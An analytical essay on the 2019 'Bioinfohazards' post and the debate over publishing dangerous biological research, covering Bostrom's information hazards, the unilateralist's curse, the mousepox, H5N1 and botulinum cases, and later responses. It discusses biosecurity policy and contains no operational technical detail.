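# The 2019 "Bioinfohazards" post and its lessons for AI publication norms

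## How dangerous biological information was handled before September 2019

"Bioinfohazards" is an essay about when people who study biological threats should share what they know. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. GreaterWrong's *Information Hazards* index of LessWrong posts dates it to 17 September 2019. The essay catalogues the harms of sharing biological information and the harms of secrecy. Biologists, journal editors and governments had been debating the subject since at least 2001, and the essay takes most of its terms from that debate.

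### Information hazards

The central term, "information hazard" or "infohazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He excluded falsehoods, whose dangers he thought were mostly obvious. The definition is still very broad, covering both film spoilers and bomb blueprints.

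Three of Nick Bostrom's types of information hazard matter most for biology. A data hazard comes from specific facts, such as the answer key to tomorrow's exam. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, if a pupil remarks that the teacher sets the same exam every year, the rest of the class can work out how to cheat. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that anyone could already have found, as when a school puts up a notice asking pupils not to use the side gate with the broken lock.

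Bostrom argues that public information can still pose an attention hazard, an idea people tend to resist because the information was already available. Someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to do it and must search for a good one. Experts who publicly discuss which ones worry them most do part of that search for him. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to information, which many people now call the Streisand effect. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

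Bostrom catalogued the harms that knowledge can cause, but he did not estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so his list is not enough to determine a publication policy.

### The unilateralist's curse

A policy also has to settle who decides whether to share information, and in practice that is often whoever has it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed why this goes wrong even when everyone means well. In one of its examples, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach. One player thinks it would be more fun to tell the coach, and can do so even though all the others want to keep the secret.

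Suppose ten researchers each find the same result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each decides independently whether to publish, and each has a 10 per cent chance of deciding wrongly. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that the result comes out is about 65 per cent. In general, if *N* people each err with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At the same error rate, the chance of publication is 10 per cent with one researcher and 88 per cent with twenty.

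The calculation assumes that the researchers make mistakes independently. Ten people with the same training and blind spot would tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure would fall towards 10 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should act alone less often than their own judgment suggests. They can talk to the others first, let the group decide, or set a higher bar for their own estimate before acting on it. In one version of the model, a person who shares the power to act with three others should wait until the initiative looks better than neutral by one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. Bostrom and colleagues also see a partial remedy in an earlier agreement among a group of scientific journals to screen submissions for misuse and take outside advice on the worrying ones. The agreement followed two papers in the early 2000s that some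 people thought might help weapons makers.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history offers plenty of mavericks who turned out to be right, which counts against their advice to defer to the group. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, though most of the colleagues who had the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that lucky mavericks may just be more memorable, and that scholars in earlier centuries were already too deferential, so some rashness did them good. The advice therefore depends on the field. Where people already say too little, more conformity makes things worse, and a rule that demands unanimity lets one excessively gloomy person block something useful. They suggest, tentatively, that modern science, which rewards being first, may have lost most of its old bias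 against acting alone, in which case the unilateralist's curse may be a greater risk there than it used to be.

### Three decisions about publication

American policy gave journal editors few options between publishing a paper in full and having the government classify it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces this to a 1985 Reagan administration directive on fundamental research, and adds that journals almost always published worrying papers in full. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) examined three cases in which people disagreed about whether full publication was right.

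The earliest case dates from 2001, when Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and readers immediately wondered whether the finding might apply to smallpox too. The researchers published their work in full. The Australian government had judged this safer, largely because another group might otherwise get the same result by accident without recognizing the danger. Critics replied that information about making smallpox worse could only endanger people. Another group at the researchers' institution objected that the experiment should not have been done because anyone could have predicted the result. Defenders pointed to the work on smallpox drugs that followed, since the paper had shown that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

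Ten years later, the authorities did try to withhold information. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his group had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. The natural virus seldom passes from person to person but had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Fouchier had sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had sent a similar one to *Nature*. The US government's biosecurity advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, reviewed both. According to Murdock and Koepsell's *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (2014), the board wanted the papers published without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Lewis and colleagues instead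 describe the advice as a recommendation not to publish. The scientists and editors agreed to redaction, but the editors made their next steps conditional on the government getting the missing details to researchers with a real need for them. Meanwhile, flu scientists declared a pause in such experiments.

The government could not arrange to share the redacted details, because no international channel existed for passing them on and no agency would take the job. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva supported full publication. The following month the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position by a majority vote. Its members had seen clarifications from the researchers and some unpublished data, and had concluded that the work was less dangerous than it first seemed. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes a blunter explanation from one member, Ken Berns: "they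 found out they couldn't make redaction work". The Dutch government delayed publication further by requiring an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript. *Nature* published its paper in May 2012 and *Science* followed later that year. The pause on research lasted into 2013.

So nobody found out whether redaction would have made anyone safer. The experts also never agreed on how large the danger was. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that their estimates of the risk of a laboratory accident in this work differed by several orders of magnitude. It also mentions a case where redaction went ahead.

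In 2013 a team from the California Department of Public Health reported botulinum toxin H, a new type of the toxin that, as far as they could tell, no existing antitoxin would neutralise. Without outside pressure, they asked the journal to let them publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment was known. Few other laboratories could then work on the problem. When some of them eventually obtained samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had kept away the researchers best placed to find the error that justified it. Paul Keim, who had chaired the American board during the flu affair, wrote afterwards that it was unethical to impede competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial motives. Lewis and colleagues infer that the restriction probably also slowed work on a treatment, though they have no measurement of the delay.

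### Against a single scale from open to secret

Lewis and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat such cases as only a matter of choosing a point on a single scale from openness to secrecy, which is how people usually discuss them.

How openly information should be shared depends on who might use it. A bad actor, meaning someone who would deliberately use it to do harm, may be a government with laboratories or a loner with none, and the same fact can be dangerous in the government's hands and useless to the loner. If the likely bad actors are few and highly skilled, publishing something easy to discover adds little risk, because they already know it or soon will, and it helps defenders. If they are many and unskilled, publishing the same discovery may give them a step that most of them would never have managed alone.

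Trying to restrict dangerous information can also backfire. Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, and Japan took this as a sign that such weapons were worth having. Late attempts at secrecy are especially bad, because a public dispute over whether a paper should have been published draws attention to both the paper and the experts' fears. Secrecy can also leave well-meaning scientists unaware of a danger, so that they run into it by accident.

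Most biological knowledge is to some degree "dual use", meaning it can serve both medicine and weapons, and most of it builds on earlier work that anyone can read. US rules on dual-use research applied to seven kinds of experiment on a listed set of organisms, and "Bioinfohazards" says it is easy to imagine hazardous work that falls outside them.

They make three recommendations. Scientists and funders should try to predict before the work begins whether it will produce hazardous information, because few good options remain once a manuscript reaches an editor. They should estimate how much the result would add to what is already available, now and after foreseeable changes in technology. When the answer is uncertain, they should be cautious, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

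They also want people to spell out who the information would help, and how much. The worst plausible outcome of the botulinum work was a new terrorist weapon that would be hard to use on a large scale, and defenders had much to gain from the sequence, so the authors lean towards at least limited disclosure. The worst plausible outcome of the mousepox work was a smallpox virus that defeats vaccines, which makes raising the alarm a weaker justification for publishing.

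Anyone who discloses dangerous information should do it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to everyone else. That may mean checking who gets access, or leaving a possible misuse out of a paper written for other purposes. This was hard with the flu papers, because the details that might help someone start a pandemic might also help the people watching for a natural one.

This is better than the dial, but it requires estimates that specialists have not been able to agree on, and it does not specify who should make them when specialists disagree. The botulinum case is also hard to reconcile with the advice to be cautious under uncertainty, because the Californian team followed that course and prolonged the uncertainty.

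### The dispute over open discussion

Lewis had already argued part of this in public. In 2018 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed discussing catastrophic risks openly and withholding only the technical detail. The contributor reasoned that defenders need the whole list of dangers to prepare, raise money and compare risks, whereas an attacker needs working knowledge of just one. The contributor also argued that specialists probably already know any idea an amateur can have in a day, and that so much dangerous material was already public that more discussion could hardly make matters worse. The proposed test was to take the improvement in humanity's chance of survival from being better prepared and subtract the added chance of catastrophe from bad actors hearing the discussion too.

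Lewis accepted that benefits had to outweigh harms, but disagreed about the size of nearly every benefit and harm. He argued that many terrorists and criminals are not very capable and may never think of an idea that looks obvious to an expert, but can pick it up from somebody else's post. Sometimes the idea is the hard part and the details follow easily, so a rule that restricts only the details protects the wrong information. He flatly denied that the world was saturated with dangerous information. He also stressed that publishing by mistake is worse than staying quiet by mistake, because only silence can be reversed later. The people able to reduce a given biological risk are usually few and easy to identify, so telling them privately achieves most of what a public post would.

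Both sides cited computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes it later. The contributor emphasized the eventual publication, and Lewis the early warning to whoever can fix the problem. Lewis added that a biological fix may be much harder to produce than a software patch.

Lewis has the better case on where to draw the line, because a ban on technical detail would still let through Bostrom's idea hazards. His point about irreversibility is weaker. Another participant replied that silence can be irreversible too. If someone had persuaded the designers of early programming languages to take security seriously, the participant argued, the world would not now depend on so much vulnerable code. People can also only raise an idea privately if they know whom to approach. Some participants had tried, and reported that the best-known thinkers were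 too busy to answer and that friends were too kind to be useful judges. Lewis invited anyone with such worries to write to him. The original contributor wanted a standing committee that would read risky ideas promptly and take responsibility for deciding whether they should be published.

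## What the post says about the risks of sharing and of secrecy

Crawford and colleagues wrote the post while helping to organise the Catalyst Biosecurity Summit, a one-day meeting planned for February 2020. It was meant to bring together synthetic biologists, policymakers and biohackers (people who do biology outside established laboratories). At least one of the three authors was an amateur. In the comments under the post, an author using the name Spiracular mentioned a bachelor's degree in a biology-related subject and a career in analysis, and described work on biological risk as a time-consuming hobby.

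"Bioinfohazards" describes the pattern in the effective altruism community that prompted it. A newcomer would bring up biological threats, somebody would say "infohazard", and the conversation would stop. Nobody could explain why, because the reasons might also be infohazards. Spiracular reported that this had happened several times in person, even after taking care over what to say. The objection was sometimes a good one, but many of the people who made it seemed to understand the word "infohazard" better than they understood disease.

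The authors thought this habit was itself dangerous. People who cannot explain why they want silence cannot agree on rules about it, and frustrated newcomers may take their conversations somewhere with no rules. To help people judge which conversations were worth having, the authors listed six ways that sharing biological information can do harm and five ways that secrecy can.

### Ideas, details and the people who might use them

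Four of the six risks of sharing combine a type of information with a type of recipient. The information may be an idea or implementation details, the practical knowledge needed to carry out an idea. The recipient may be a bad actor or a careless actor, meaning someone who would do harm by acting on information without seeing or minding the risk.

Sharing an idea can bring it to a bad actor who would not have thought of it. The authors point out that people who study biological threats are often better educated or more creative than people who want to carry them out, and probably far outnumber them. Researchers are therefore likely to come up with more dangerous ideas than terrorists do. In the authors' invented example, a researcher publishes a report on weaknesses in the water supply of "Exemplandia", and terrorists read it and attack.

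The same idea can reach a careless actor, and Crawford and colleagues give a real example of this. In 1997 New Zealand officials refused an application to release a virus that kills rabbits, which Australia was already using for pest control. Somebody smuggled the virus in and released it anyway. Crawford and colleagues write that the authorities believe farmers were responsible. New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment was less definite in *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) saga, a biosecurity/bio-control fiasco* (1998), attributing the illegal import to "a person or persons unknown" and only the later spreading to farmers.

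The case illustrates the unilateralist's curse well, because the officials who assessed the virus had decided against it and one dissenter was enough to overrule them. It illustrates an information hazard less well, because anyone could already have learned about the Australian programme, and the Commissioner traced the episode to a mix of social, economic, scientific and organisational causes, including problems of trust.

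Some bad actors already know what they want to make but do not know how to make it. The authors cite Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* and say that missing technical knowledge has held back weapons programmes, especially those of terrorists and others with little money. The authors expect information to matter more, and practical skill less, as laboratory automation improves.

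Details can also reach careless people. In one invented case, a student assistant repeats an experiment she heard about at a conference, without noticing the few inconspicuous sentences of safety warning in the original paper. The authors expect more such accidents as equipment gets cheaper and more people work outside universities, some without ever having learned safe procedures.

"Bioinfohazards" also describes a "second-degree" variant, in which the information first goes to someone who is likely to pass it on. In the example, a researcher finds that a fictional disease could spread from guinea pigs to people, and tells a journalist so that pet owners get a warning. The journalist also publicises the methods, to give the researcher credit. Before telling anyone, researchers should therefore ask whether that person's job rewards spreading information.

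The post's discussion of careless actors is a more useful addition than its distinction between ideas and data, which Bostrom had already made. Precautions that work on careless actors can fail badly with bad actors. A prominent warning about why the experiment was dangerous might have stopped the student, but a terrorist might also have learned from it which experiment to try. The post never discusses this conflict, though its examples contain it.

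### Later technology and bad first impressions

Information can also become dangerous after publication. A paper that only a few specialists can use today may be useful to many more people once laboratory techniques become cheaper. The authors suggest asking whether information could be dangerous in five, ten or a hundred years, and comparing that risk with how useful the information is and how soon it would come out anyway. They do not say how to make the comparison. Taken literally, the hundred-year question could rule out publishing much of ordinary biology.

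The last risk of sharing is idea inoculation, in which a poor first presentation of an idea makes people dismiss better versions later. The three authors worry that this could happen to proposals for restricting risky publications. If the first people to make such a proposal have too little standing, they may well set the idea back, a risk the authors were running themselves. They describe idea inoculation as nearly the reverse of the Streisand effect, because an attempt to publicise an idea causes people to ignore it.

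Idea inoculation does not fit well in a list of information hazards, because Bostrom limited the term to true information. In one of the post's two examples, a biologist promises a huge advance within two years but turns out to be a fraud, and funders then abandon the whole field. The promise was false, so this is a harm from misinformation. In the other example, a biohacker's failed self-experiment makes the news and lawmakers respond by preventing useful research.

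Crawford and colleagues also name two risks but don't develop them, because they found them too abstract to treat briefly and thought their other categories partly covered them. One is that a harmless fact may be only a few steps of reasoning away from a dangerous one. The other is attention hazard, which they extend beyond Bostrom's worry about experts pointing out known dangers. They think even useful ideas in the hands of clever people can lead to catastrophe if the ideas attract enough attention and money. Their example, which is the post's only mention of AI, is the fear about how fast AI was developing and how much people were investing in it.

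### What secrecy costs

The most obvious risk of secrecy is lost progress. People trying to prevent outbreaks need information and one another's ideas to develop vaccines and other defences. In one of the post's hypothetical cases, researchers learn that a new virus is more dangerous than anyone thought but keep quiet for fear of inspiring a weapon, so laboratories continue handling it under the old safety procedures. In another, well-meaning people avoid discussing a threat while attackers discuss it, so only the attackers are prepared. Politicians may also see no reason to fund defences against dangers the public has never heard of.

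Secrecy can also let dangerous work continue. Ethics boards, lawmakers and journalists cannot intervene in research they do not know about, and the people doing it may have grown used to the risk. The authors think informal checks matter too, and that researchers underestimate how much a friend's objection can change their minds.

Their best evidence for this comes from the early days of genetic engineering. Janet Mertz, a student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told people on a training course about her laboratory's plan to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was appalled. Berg recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg* that Pollack telephoned to ask whether he had realised how dangerous the experiment would be. Berg was indignant but backed away from the experiment,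 according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

The post misspells the student's name as "Metz" and wrongly dates the conversation to 1972, which it describes as a year before "the Asilomar Conference". Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, date the conversation to June 1971. There were also two conferences at Asilomar, in California. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the first, in January 1973, dealt with laboratory safety, and the better-known second, in February 1975, produced guidelines for combining DNA from different species.

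The example still holds despite these mistakes, but it supports private conversation as much as publication. Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it. According to Pollack and Cobb, the two feared retaliation from James Watson, the director of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Pollack was teaching. A telephone call stopped one experiment, but it took an open letter, which Berg and ten other scientists published in 1974, to pause such work around the world.

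The post's next category is siloing, which means dividing work so that each person sees only part of it. It describes a hypothetical company that takes orders for laboratory work, protects its customers' privacy, and splits each order among workers who cannot tell that they are jointly making something dangerous. It also cites a real test in which *The Guardian* ordered part of the smallpox genome from a commercial supplier and had it delivered to a home address.

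Secrecy also makes it harder for a field to attract money and talent. In the post's example, a gifted biology graduate looks through effective altruists' discussions, finds little about the worst biological risks, concludes that the community does not take them seriously, and goes to work on something else.

The last risk of secrecy is the Streisand effect. Barbra Streisand tried to have a photograph of her seaside mansion removed from a large collection of pictures of the California coast. Only one or two people had shown interest in the photograph before, and her attempt made it famous. The authors think the same could happen to a hazardous paper with few readers if someone publicly called for its removal. Strict rules can also backfire if frustrated members of an online group leave and start another with hardly any rules.

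Nobody knows how often suppression backfires. In 2021, Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the distant future, reviewed the main writing on information hazards and pointed out that people do not hear about suppression when it succeeds, so they cannot compare the failures with the successes. Most accounts of the Streisand effect also reuse the same ten or so examples.

### The smallpox genome

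The smallpox genome, the full sequence of the virus's DNA, is freely available online. "Bioinfohazards" mentions it in three categories, so it is a good test of what the post's scheme can do.

"Bioinfohazards" first mentions the smallpox genome as an example of implementation details that could reach a bad actor. A government could pay scientists to rebuild the virus from the sequence, and the authors think it possible that one has already done so in secret. The post then uses the genome as an example of information made dangerous by later technology. When scientists put it online, nobody could make a virus from a sequence, but printing DNA has since become much cheaper. Pollack and Cobb provide better evidence for this than the post does, reporting that Canadian scientists reconstructed horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, in 2016.

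These two entries describe a single danger at different times. A reader who used the list as a scorecard would count it twice.

The genome appears a third time under the Streisand effect. The authors think more people have probably learned about it through attempts to suppress it than through ordinary searching, but they do not say who made the attempts or when. They add that if there had been fewer articles about lapses in monitoring orders for printed DNA, some dangerous people might have assumed the monitoring was careful. This is an attention hazard rather than an example of the Streisand effect, since nobody was trying to suppress anything. One of those articles was presumably about *The Guardian*'s test, which the authors also use to show that secrecy is harmful. Reporters who expose a gap in security help both the people who could close it and the people who could use it, and the scheme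 does not rank these two effects.

Someone deciding now whether to take the genome down would have reasons on both sides. Removing it could help keep the details from a bad actor, a risk that grows as technology improves. But the removal would be news, and the attention could lead people to the copies that others still have (the Streisand effect). It could also slow progress if researchers need the sequence to develop tests or treatments. The post doesn't settle the question, because the person deciding would still have to estimate how many people could make use of the sequence, what else they would need, and how much the defenders would lose. Those estimates might have favoured publication originally but count against it today.

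### How well the examples support the argument

The authors give 32 examples and label 20 of them "toy" examples, meaning invented ones. Three categories have no real example: ideas reaching bad actors, idea inoculation and lost progress. This is a serious gap, because the fear of giving bad actors ideas is a large part of why people say "infohazard", and lost progress is the main argument against secrecy. The post therefore has no real cases on either side of the central dispute. Invented examples can show how a harm might happen but not how often it does, though they have an advantage in this subject because an accurate account of a dangerous idea might itself be hazardous.

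Several of the post's real examples do not support its points. It presents a biohacker who publicly injected himself with a muscle-growth treatment as the likely inspiration for a biotech executive who later injected himself with an untested herpes treatment, but it offers no evidence of the connection. To show that secrecy keeps talent away, it cites laboratories that gave up research on dangerous microbes because regulation made it too expensive. But a laboratory could face that expense even if it published everything.

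They also list accidental shipments of live anthrax by an American military laboratory under siloing, and say that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has made similar mistakes. Pollack and Cobb describe one from 2014, when the CDC accidentally sent live samples to three laboratories and potentially exposed 84 of its workers. The recipients did not know what they had, which may be why the authors thought of siloing. But the senders had made a mistake too, nobody was keeping a secret, and more openness about research would not obviously have helped.

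The post's bird flu example is factually wrong. Crawford and colleagues write that the American and Dutch governments "banned publication" of papers containing the methods, and that the Americans later reversed the ban. They add that other scientists could have used the research to work on a vaccine if the researchers had been allowed to publish. The American government did not ban publication. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) described the advice to leave out the details as "non-binding" in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The government agreed to full publication in April 2012, according to Collins's *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012).

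The Dutch export licence came closer to a ban. The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* reports that many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper but had no legal means to do it. If Fouchier had published without the licence, he might have faced up to six years in prison. He received it on 27 April 2012, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). The dispute delayed other scientists' access to the two papers by a few months, and by the time of the post they had been able to read both for seven years.

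The authors may have been thinking of a different restriction. The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains that from October 2014 to December 2017, the American government paused funding for experiments likely to make certain viruses more harmful or more contagious. The pause limited what researchers could do with public money but did not stop anyone from publishing. The authors list the case under siloing, but even if they had described it correctly, it would be an example of lost progress.

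### What the authors conclude and what they leave out

Crawford and colleagues conclude that preventing biological catastrophes gets too little money and discussion. They think effective altruists have sometimes been too quick to turn conversations about biology into conversations about infohazards. They do not want people to publish everything, but they want decisions about sharing to consider the people who could use the information for defence as well as bad and careless actors. They think discussions should be mainly about how to improve biosecurity, with the hazards of the information as one consideration among others.

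The evidence in "Bioinfohazards" that people have been too quick to end conversations comes mostly from its authors' own experience. An outsider can tell from it that conversations ended, but not how many of them should have.

"Bioinfohazards" does not rank the eleven risks or estimate how likely any of them is, and it offers no guidance for cases where the risks of sharing and of secrecy look evenly balanced. Lewis and colleagues had recommended caution in that situation. Two people could therefore agree with every category in the post and still make opposite decisions about the same paper.

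The authors also chose not to discuss different audiences, referring readers to Lewis's article instead. But they say that for some ideas, telling one key researcher, or publishing in the journal of an obscure subfield, brings almost all the benefit of sharing and avoids most of the risk. This concession is bigger than they seem to realise, because many of the harms they attribute to secrecy come from telling nobody, and a few well-chosen conversations could avoid them, as Pollack's telephone call did.

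Private conversations help much less with recruitment, because nobody knows whom to tell. A graduate who has not yet entered the field has no trusted contacts in it and can learn only from what people say in public. This is probably the best argument for the open discussion that "Bioinfohazards" advocates, but the post supports it only with a hypothetical graduate and a complaint about regulation.

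## How readers and biosecurity specialists responded, 2019 to 2023

Gregory Lewis, a specialist whose work "Bioinfohazards" recommends, gave the most detailed criticism of the post in a comment on its Effective Altruism Forum version. Lewis, who led the study of the mousepox, bird flu and botulinum cases, agreed with the authors about which topics were risky but thought they had misread why people in biosecurity say so little in public. He wrote that the main reason was often, and perhaps usually, unrelated to information hazards.

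### Other reasons for discretion

Lewis first argued that newcomers to biosecurity join a field that experts have worked on for decades. He said effective altruists in biosecurity worry about the same problems as everyone else, only on a larger scale, and that measures against small outbreaks tend to help against catastrophic ones too. As he understood it, effective altruists working on AI safety worry about different problems from mainstream AI ethicists. Lewis had three degrees and about five years' experience in medicine and public health, which made his credentials average and his experience well below average at most of the expert meetings he attended. He conceded that some of this was needless credentialism, but he thought experts had probably already found most of the easy improvements.

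The field is also political. Lewis's example was better governance of dual-use research, which people can discuss without helping a terrorist, but powerful institutions care a great deal about it. A clumsy public proposal can put people off better versions of the same idea, alienate those whose support it needs, and discredit effective altruists generally. Lewis said established experts liked his colleagues and wanted new ideas. But some were taking a professional risk by supporting effective altruists at all, and they were wary of large numbers of inexperienced people getting involved in delicate matters.

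Spiracular, the account that posted the essay, conceded in reply that it had perhaps given too little weight to politics and reputation, and that there were good reasons why useful work in the field tended to require credentials. Spiracular also found that last conclusion personally alienating, and said the essay would never have existed without some urge to resist it. Spiracular added that a mature hierarchy did not prove a field was competent, and proposed testing competence by asking whether Lewis or his talented friends, when they had a good, workable idea, usually discovered that somebody had already tried it.

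Lewis answered that this was somewhat true. He said effective altruists would want much the same things from a disease surveillance system as anyone else, and able professionals with billions of dollars had been working on such systems for years. Colleagues sometimes told him that other people were already trying to do everything he wanted. When an obvious improvement had not happened, the usual obstacle was getting governments, scientists and industry to agree to it. He still saw room for outsiders' ideas, especially if people inside the field helped translate them. Spiracular said this explained why specialists saw winning support as the main bottleneck.

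Lewis gives a convincing account of why specialists are discreet, but it doesn't explain the conversations that Spiracular had seen end at the word "infohazard". If the people who ended them were really worried about politics, they were giving the wrong reason. People can usually explain political sensitivity openly, as Lewis had just done in a public comment. A newcomer who hears that a proposal might annoy a government department can learn about the department, but one who hears only "infohazard" learns nothing and may conclude that the subject is closed. Neither Lewis nor Spiracular had any evidence beyond experience about how often each reason explained the silence.

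### From a taxonomy to a guide

LessWrong's moderators "curate" a few posts, recommending them to the whole site. The moderator who curated "Bioinfohazards" had not seen anyone set out the risks of secrecy so concretely before, and thought the essay was useful for information hazards outside biology too. But the moderator called it more a taxonomy than a guide, and asked for a follow-up on how to tell whether discussing a new topic in public would do more good than harm.

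Spiracular had already partly done this in a comment that sorted topics by whether they were good or bad to discuss openly. The good topics included vaccines, broadly useful antiviral drugs, virus detection, sanitation, and ways to report laboratory hazards and make reporting normal. They also included the state of funding, the skills people should learn, and whom talented people should talk to. The bad topics included specific threats, methods of spreading disease, much of the related synthetic biology, and arguments about whether particular groups would want to use disease as a weapon. Spiracular thought specialists might still usefully discuss the bad topics among themselves.

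The bad list also included specific weaknesses in defences, especially ones that people could exploit reliably. Spiracular made a partial exception for anyone who published a complete solution along with the weakness, but the list still went further than the essay. Crawford and colleagues had used *The Guardian*'s purchase of smallpox DNA as an example of the dangers of secrecy, whereas under Spiracular's list a newspaper should hesitate to publish such a story until somebody has a fix. The list would also have let the biology graduate in the essay's example learn about funding and careers without reading about any particular weapon.

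One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly agreed with the lists but pointed out that novelists do not follow them. Near-future science fiction writers often have scientific training, research their plots carefully, and describe plausible attacks in stories more inspiring than any technical paper. The reader named none of them, to avoid creating an attention hazard. A commenter on Crawford and colleagues' essay argued that people who worry about information hazards should be willing to discuss them when that helps to prevent a disaster, because it is hard to justify preparing for something you refuse to acknowledge.

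A list of topics doesn't help with topics it leaves out, and several readers told Spiracular they wanted to know the reasoning behind the choices. Spiracular found the reasoning hard to explain because it had come to feel obvious, but explained it during an argument with another reader after the pandemic had begun. That reader suggested discussing more basic facts, such as how to disinfect a wound or purify water. Spiracular replied that basic facts are not always safe, and may need more care than sophisticated ones because more amateurs can understand them. The reader had meant only basic facts within the good topics, so they did not really disagree, but Spiracular then added a checklist to the original lists.

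The checklist starts with the rough size of the audience, who is likely to be in it, and what its most extreme members might do. The user then considers whether the information helps attackers or defenders more, and by how much, and looks for any single consideration that outweighs the rest. The user also checks for things that are easy to miss: future technology, idea inoculation, and unintended readers. It also helps to imagine that sharing has gone badly and ask why. Finally, the user asks how far to trust the resulting judgment, and whether to sleep on it, withhold the information or consult someone else. Lewis had also recommended getting a second opinion.

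Spiracular illustrated the first two steps with a cult member who had deliberately given people food poisoning. Telling ten million random people about the case would protect almost none of them, and at least one would probably be nasty enough to be inspired by it. "Bioinfohazards" mentions the case, but to a much smaller audience that was mostly interested in preventing such attacks. By contrast, telling people that a virus enters the body through mucous membranes helps them protect themselves and is of little use to an attacker.

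Suppose one person in ten million would misuse a fact. An audience of ten million contains one such person on average, and has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. For an audience of 100, the chance is 1 in 100,000. If misusers are a hundred times more common, the larger audience contains 100 of them on average, and the smaller one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any. Nobody knows the true rate, and it would differ between facts, since a misuser also has to be able to act on the fact.

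A larger audience multiplies the benefits as well. If the average reader gains *b* from a fact and one reader in ten million misuses it, doing harm *h*, the expected effect of telling *N* people is *N* × (*b* − *h*/10,000,000). Increasing *N* enlarges the net gain or loss but cannot turn one into the other. Sharing does more good than harm as long as *h* is less than ten million times *b*.

The average benefit per reader often falls as the audience grows. If only fifty people can repair a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, telling them brings nearly all the benefit, and each further reader adds mostly risk. Advice about washing a wound is useful to almost everyone, so its benefit keeps growing with the audience. The most useful question about audience size is therefore how many of the additional readers could do anything good with the information.

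### Potency and counterfactual rarity

Even a short checklist would be tiresome to apply to every remark. In February 2020 Michael Aird of Convergence Analysis, a research group working on catastrophic risks, published a quicker test on LessWrong, which is meant to show when the potential harm from sharing information deserves proper thought. *Information hazards: why you should care and what you can do* argues that sharing true information can sometimes do very substantial harm, particularly when the people sharing it study advanced technologies or catastrophic risks. But worrying about this all the time would be paralysing and unnecessary.

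The test uses two properties of the information. Potency is how much the information could change what happens, and counterfactual rarity is how unlikely it is that people would have the information anyway. A film spoiler has little potency, so sharing it doesn't require expert advice. The smallpox genome is potent but not rare, because it has been freely available online for years, so one more link to it changes little. The genetic sequence of the supposedly untreatable botulinum toxin scored high on both in 2013, because it looked dangerous and hardly anyone else could have obtained it. Under the test, someone with information like this should stop and think, and Aird then describes a range of things they could do.

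This would have prevented many of the interruptions that annoyed Spiracular, since much of the biology talk at social gatherings is neither potent nor rare. But rarity is hard to judge, because something every virologist knows may be new to the people who might misuse it. Anyone who measures rarity by what is available online will therefore miss Bostrom's attention hazards.

The mousepox dispute shows how much can depend on this judgment. If the result was obvious, or another laboratory might have got it by accident, it was less rare, which favours publication. Critics worried about people who would never have thought of it unaided, to whom it was rare. The test helps show where the two sides disagree, but someone still has to estimate which readers would have learned the fact anyway.

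### How the pandemic changed opinions of the post

The moderator curated the essay before COVID-19, and doubted at the time that effective altruists needed to give biosecurity a much higher profile. The moderator thought that the rest of civilisation was doing an "okay-ish job" and that most useful work needed specialists.

Early in the pandemic, a dispute arose on LessWrong over whether to delete a post criticising the CDC's response to the virus, since the CDC was the authority Americans were supposed to listen to in the crisis. "Bioinfohazards" had hardly considered this kind of information hazard. Someone with the power to delete the post spent several hours writing an answer, then published it for discussion as *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*. A commenter in that discussion linked to "Bioinfohazards" on 9 March 2020, according to the essay's LessWrong page.

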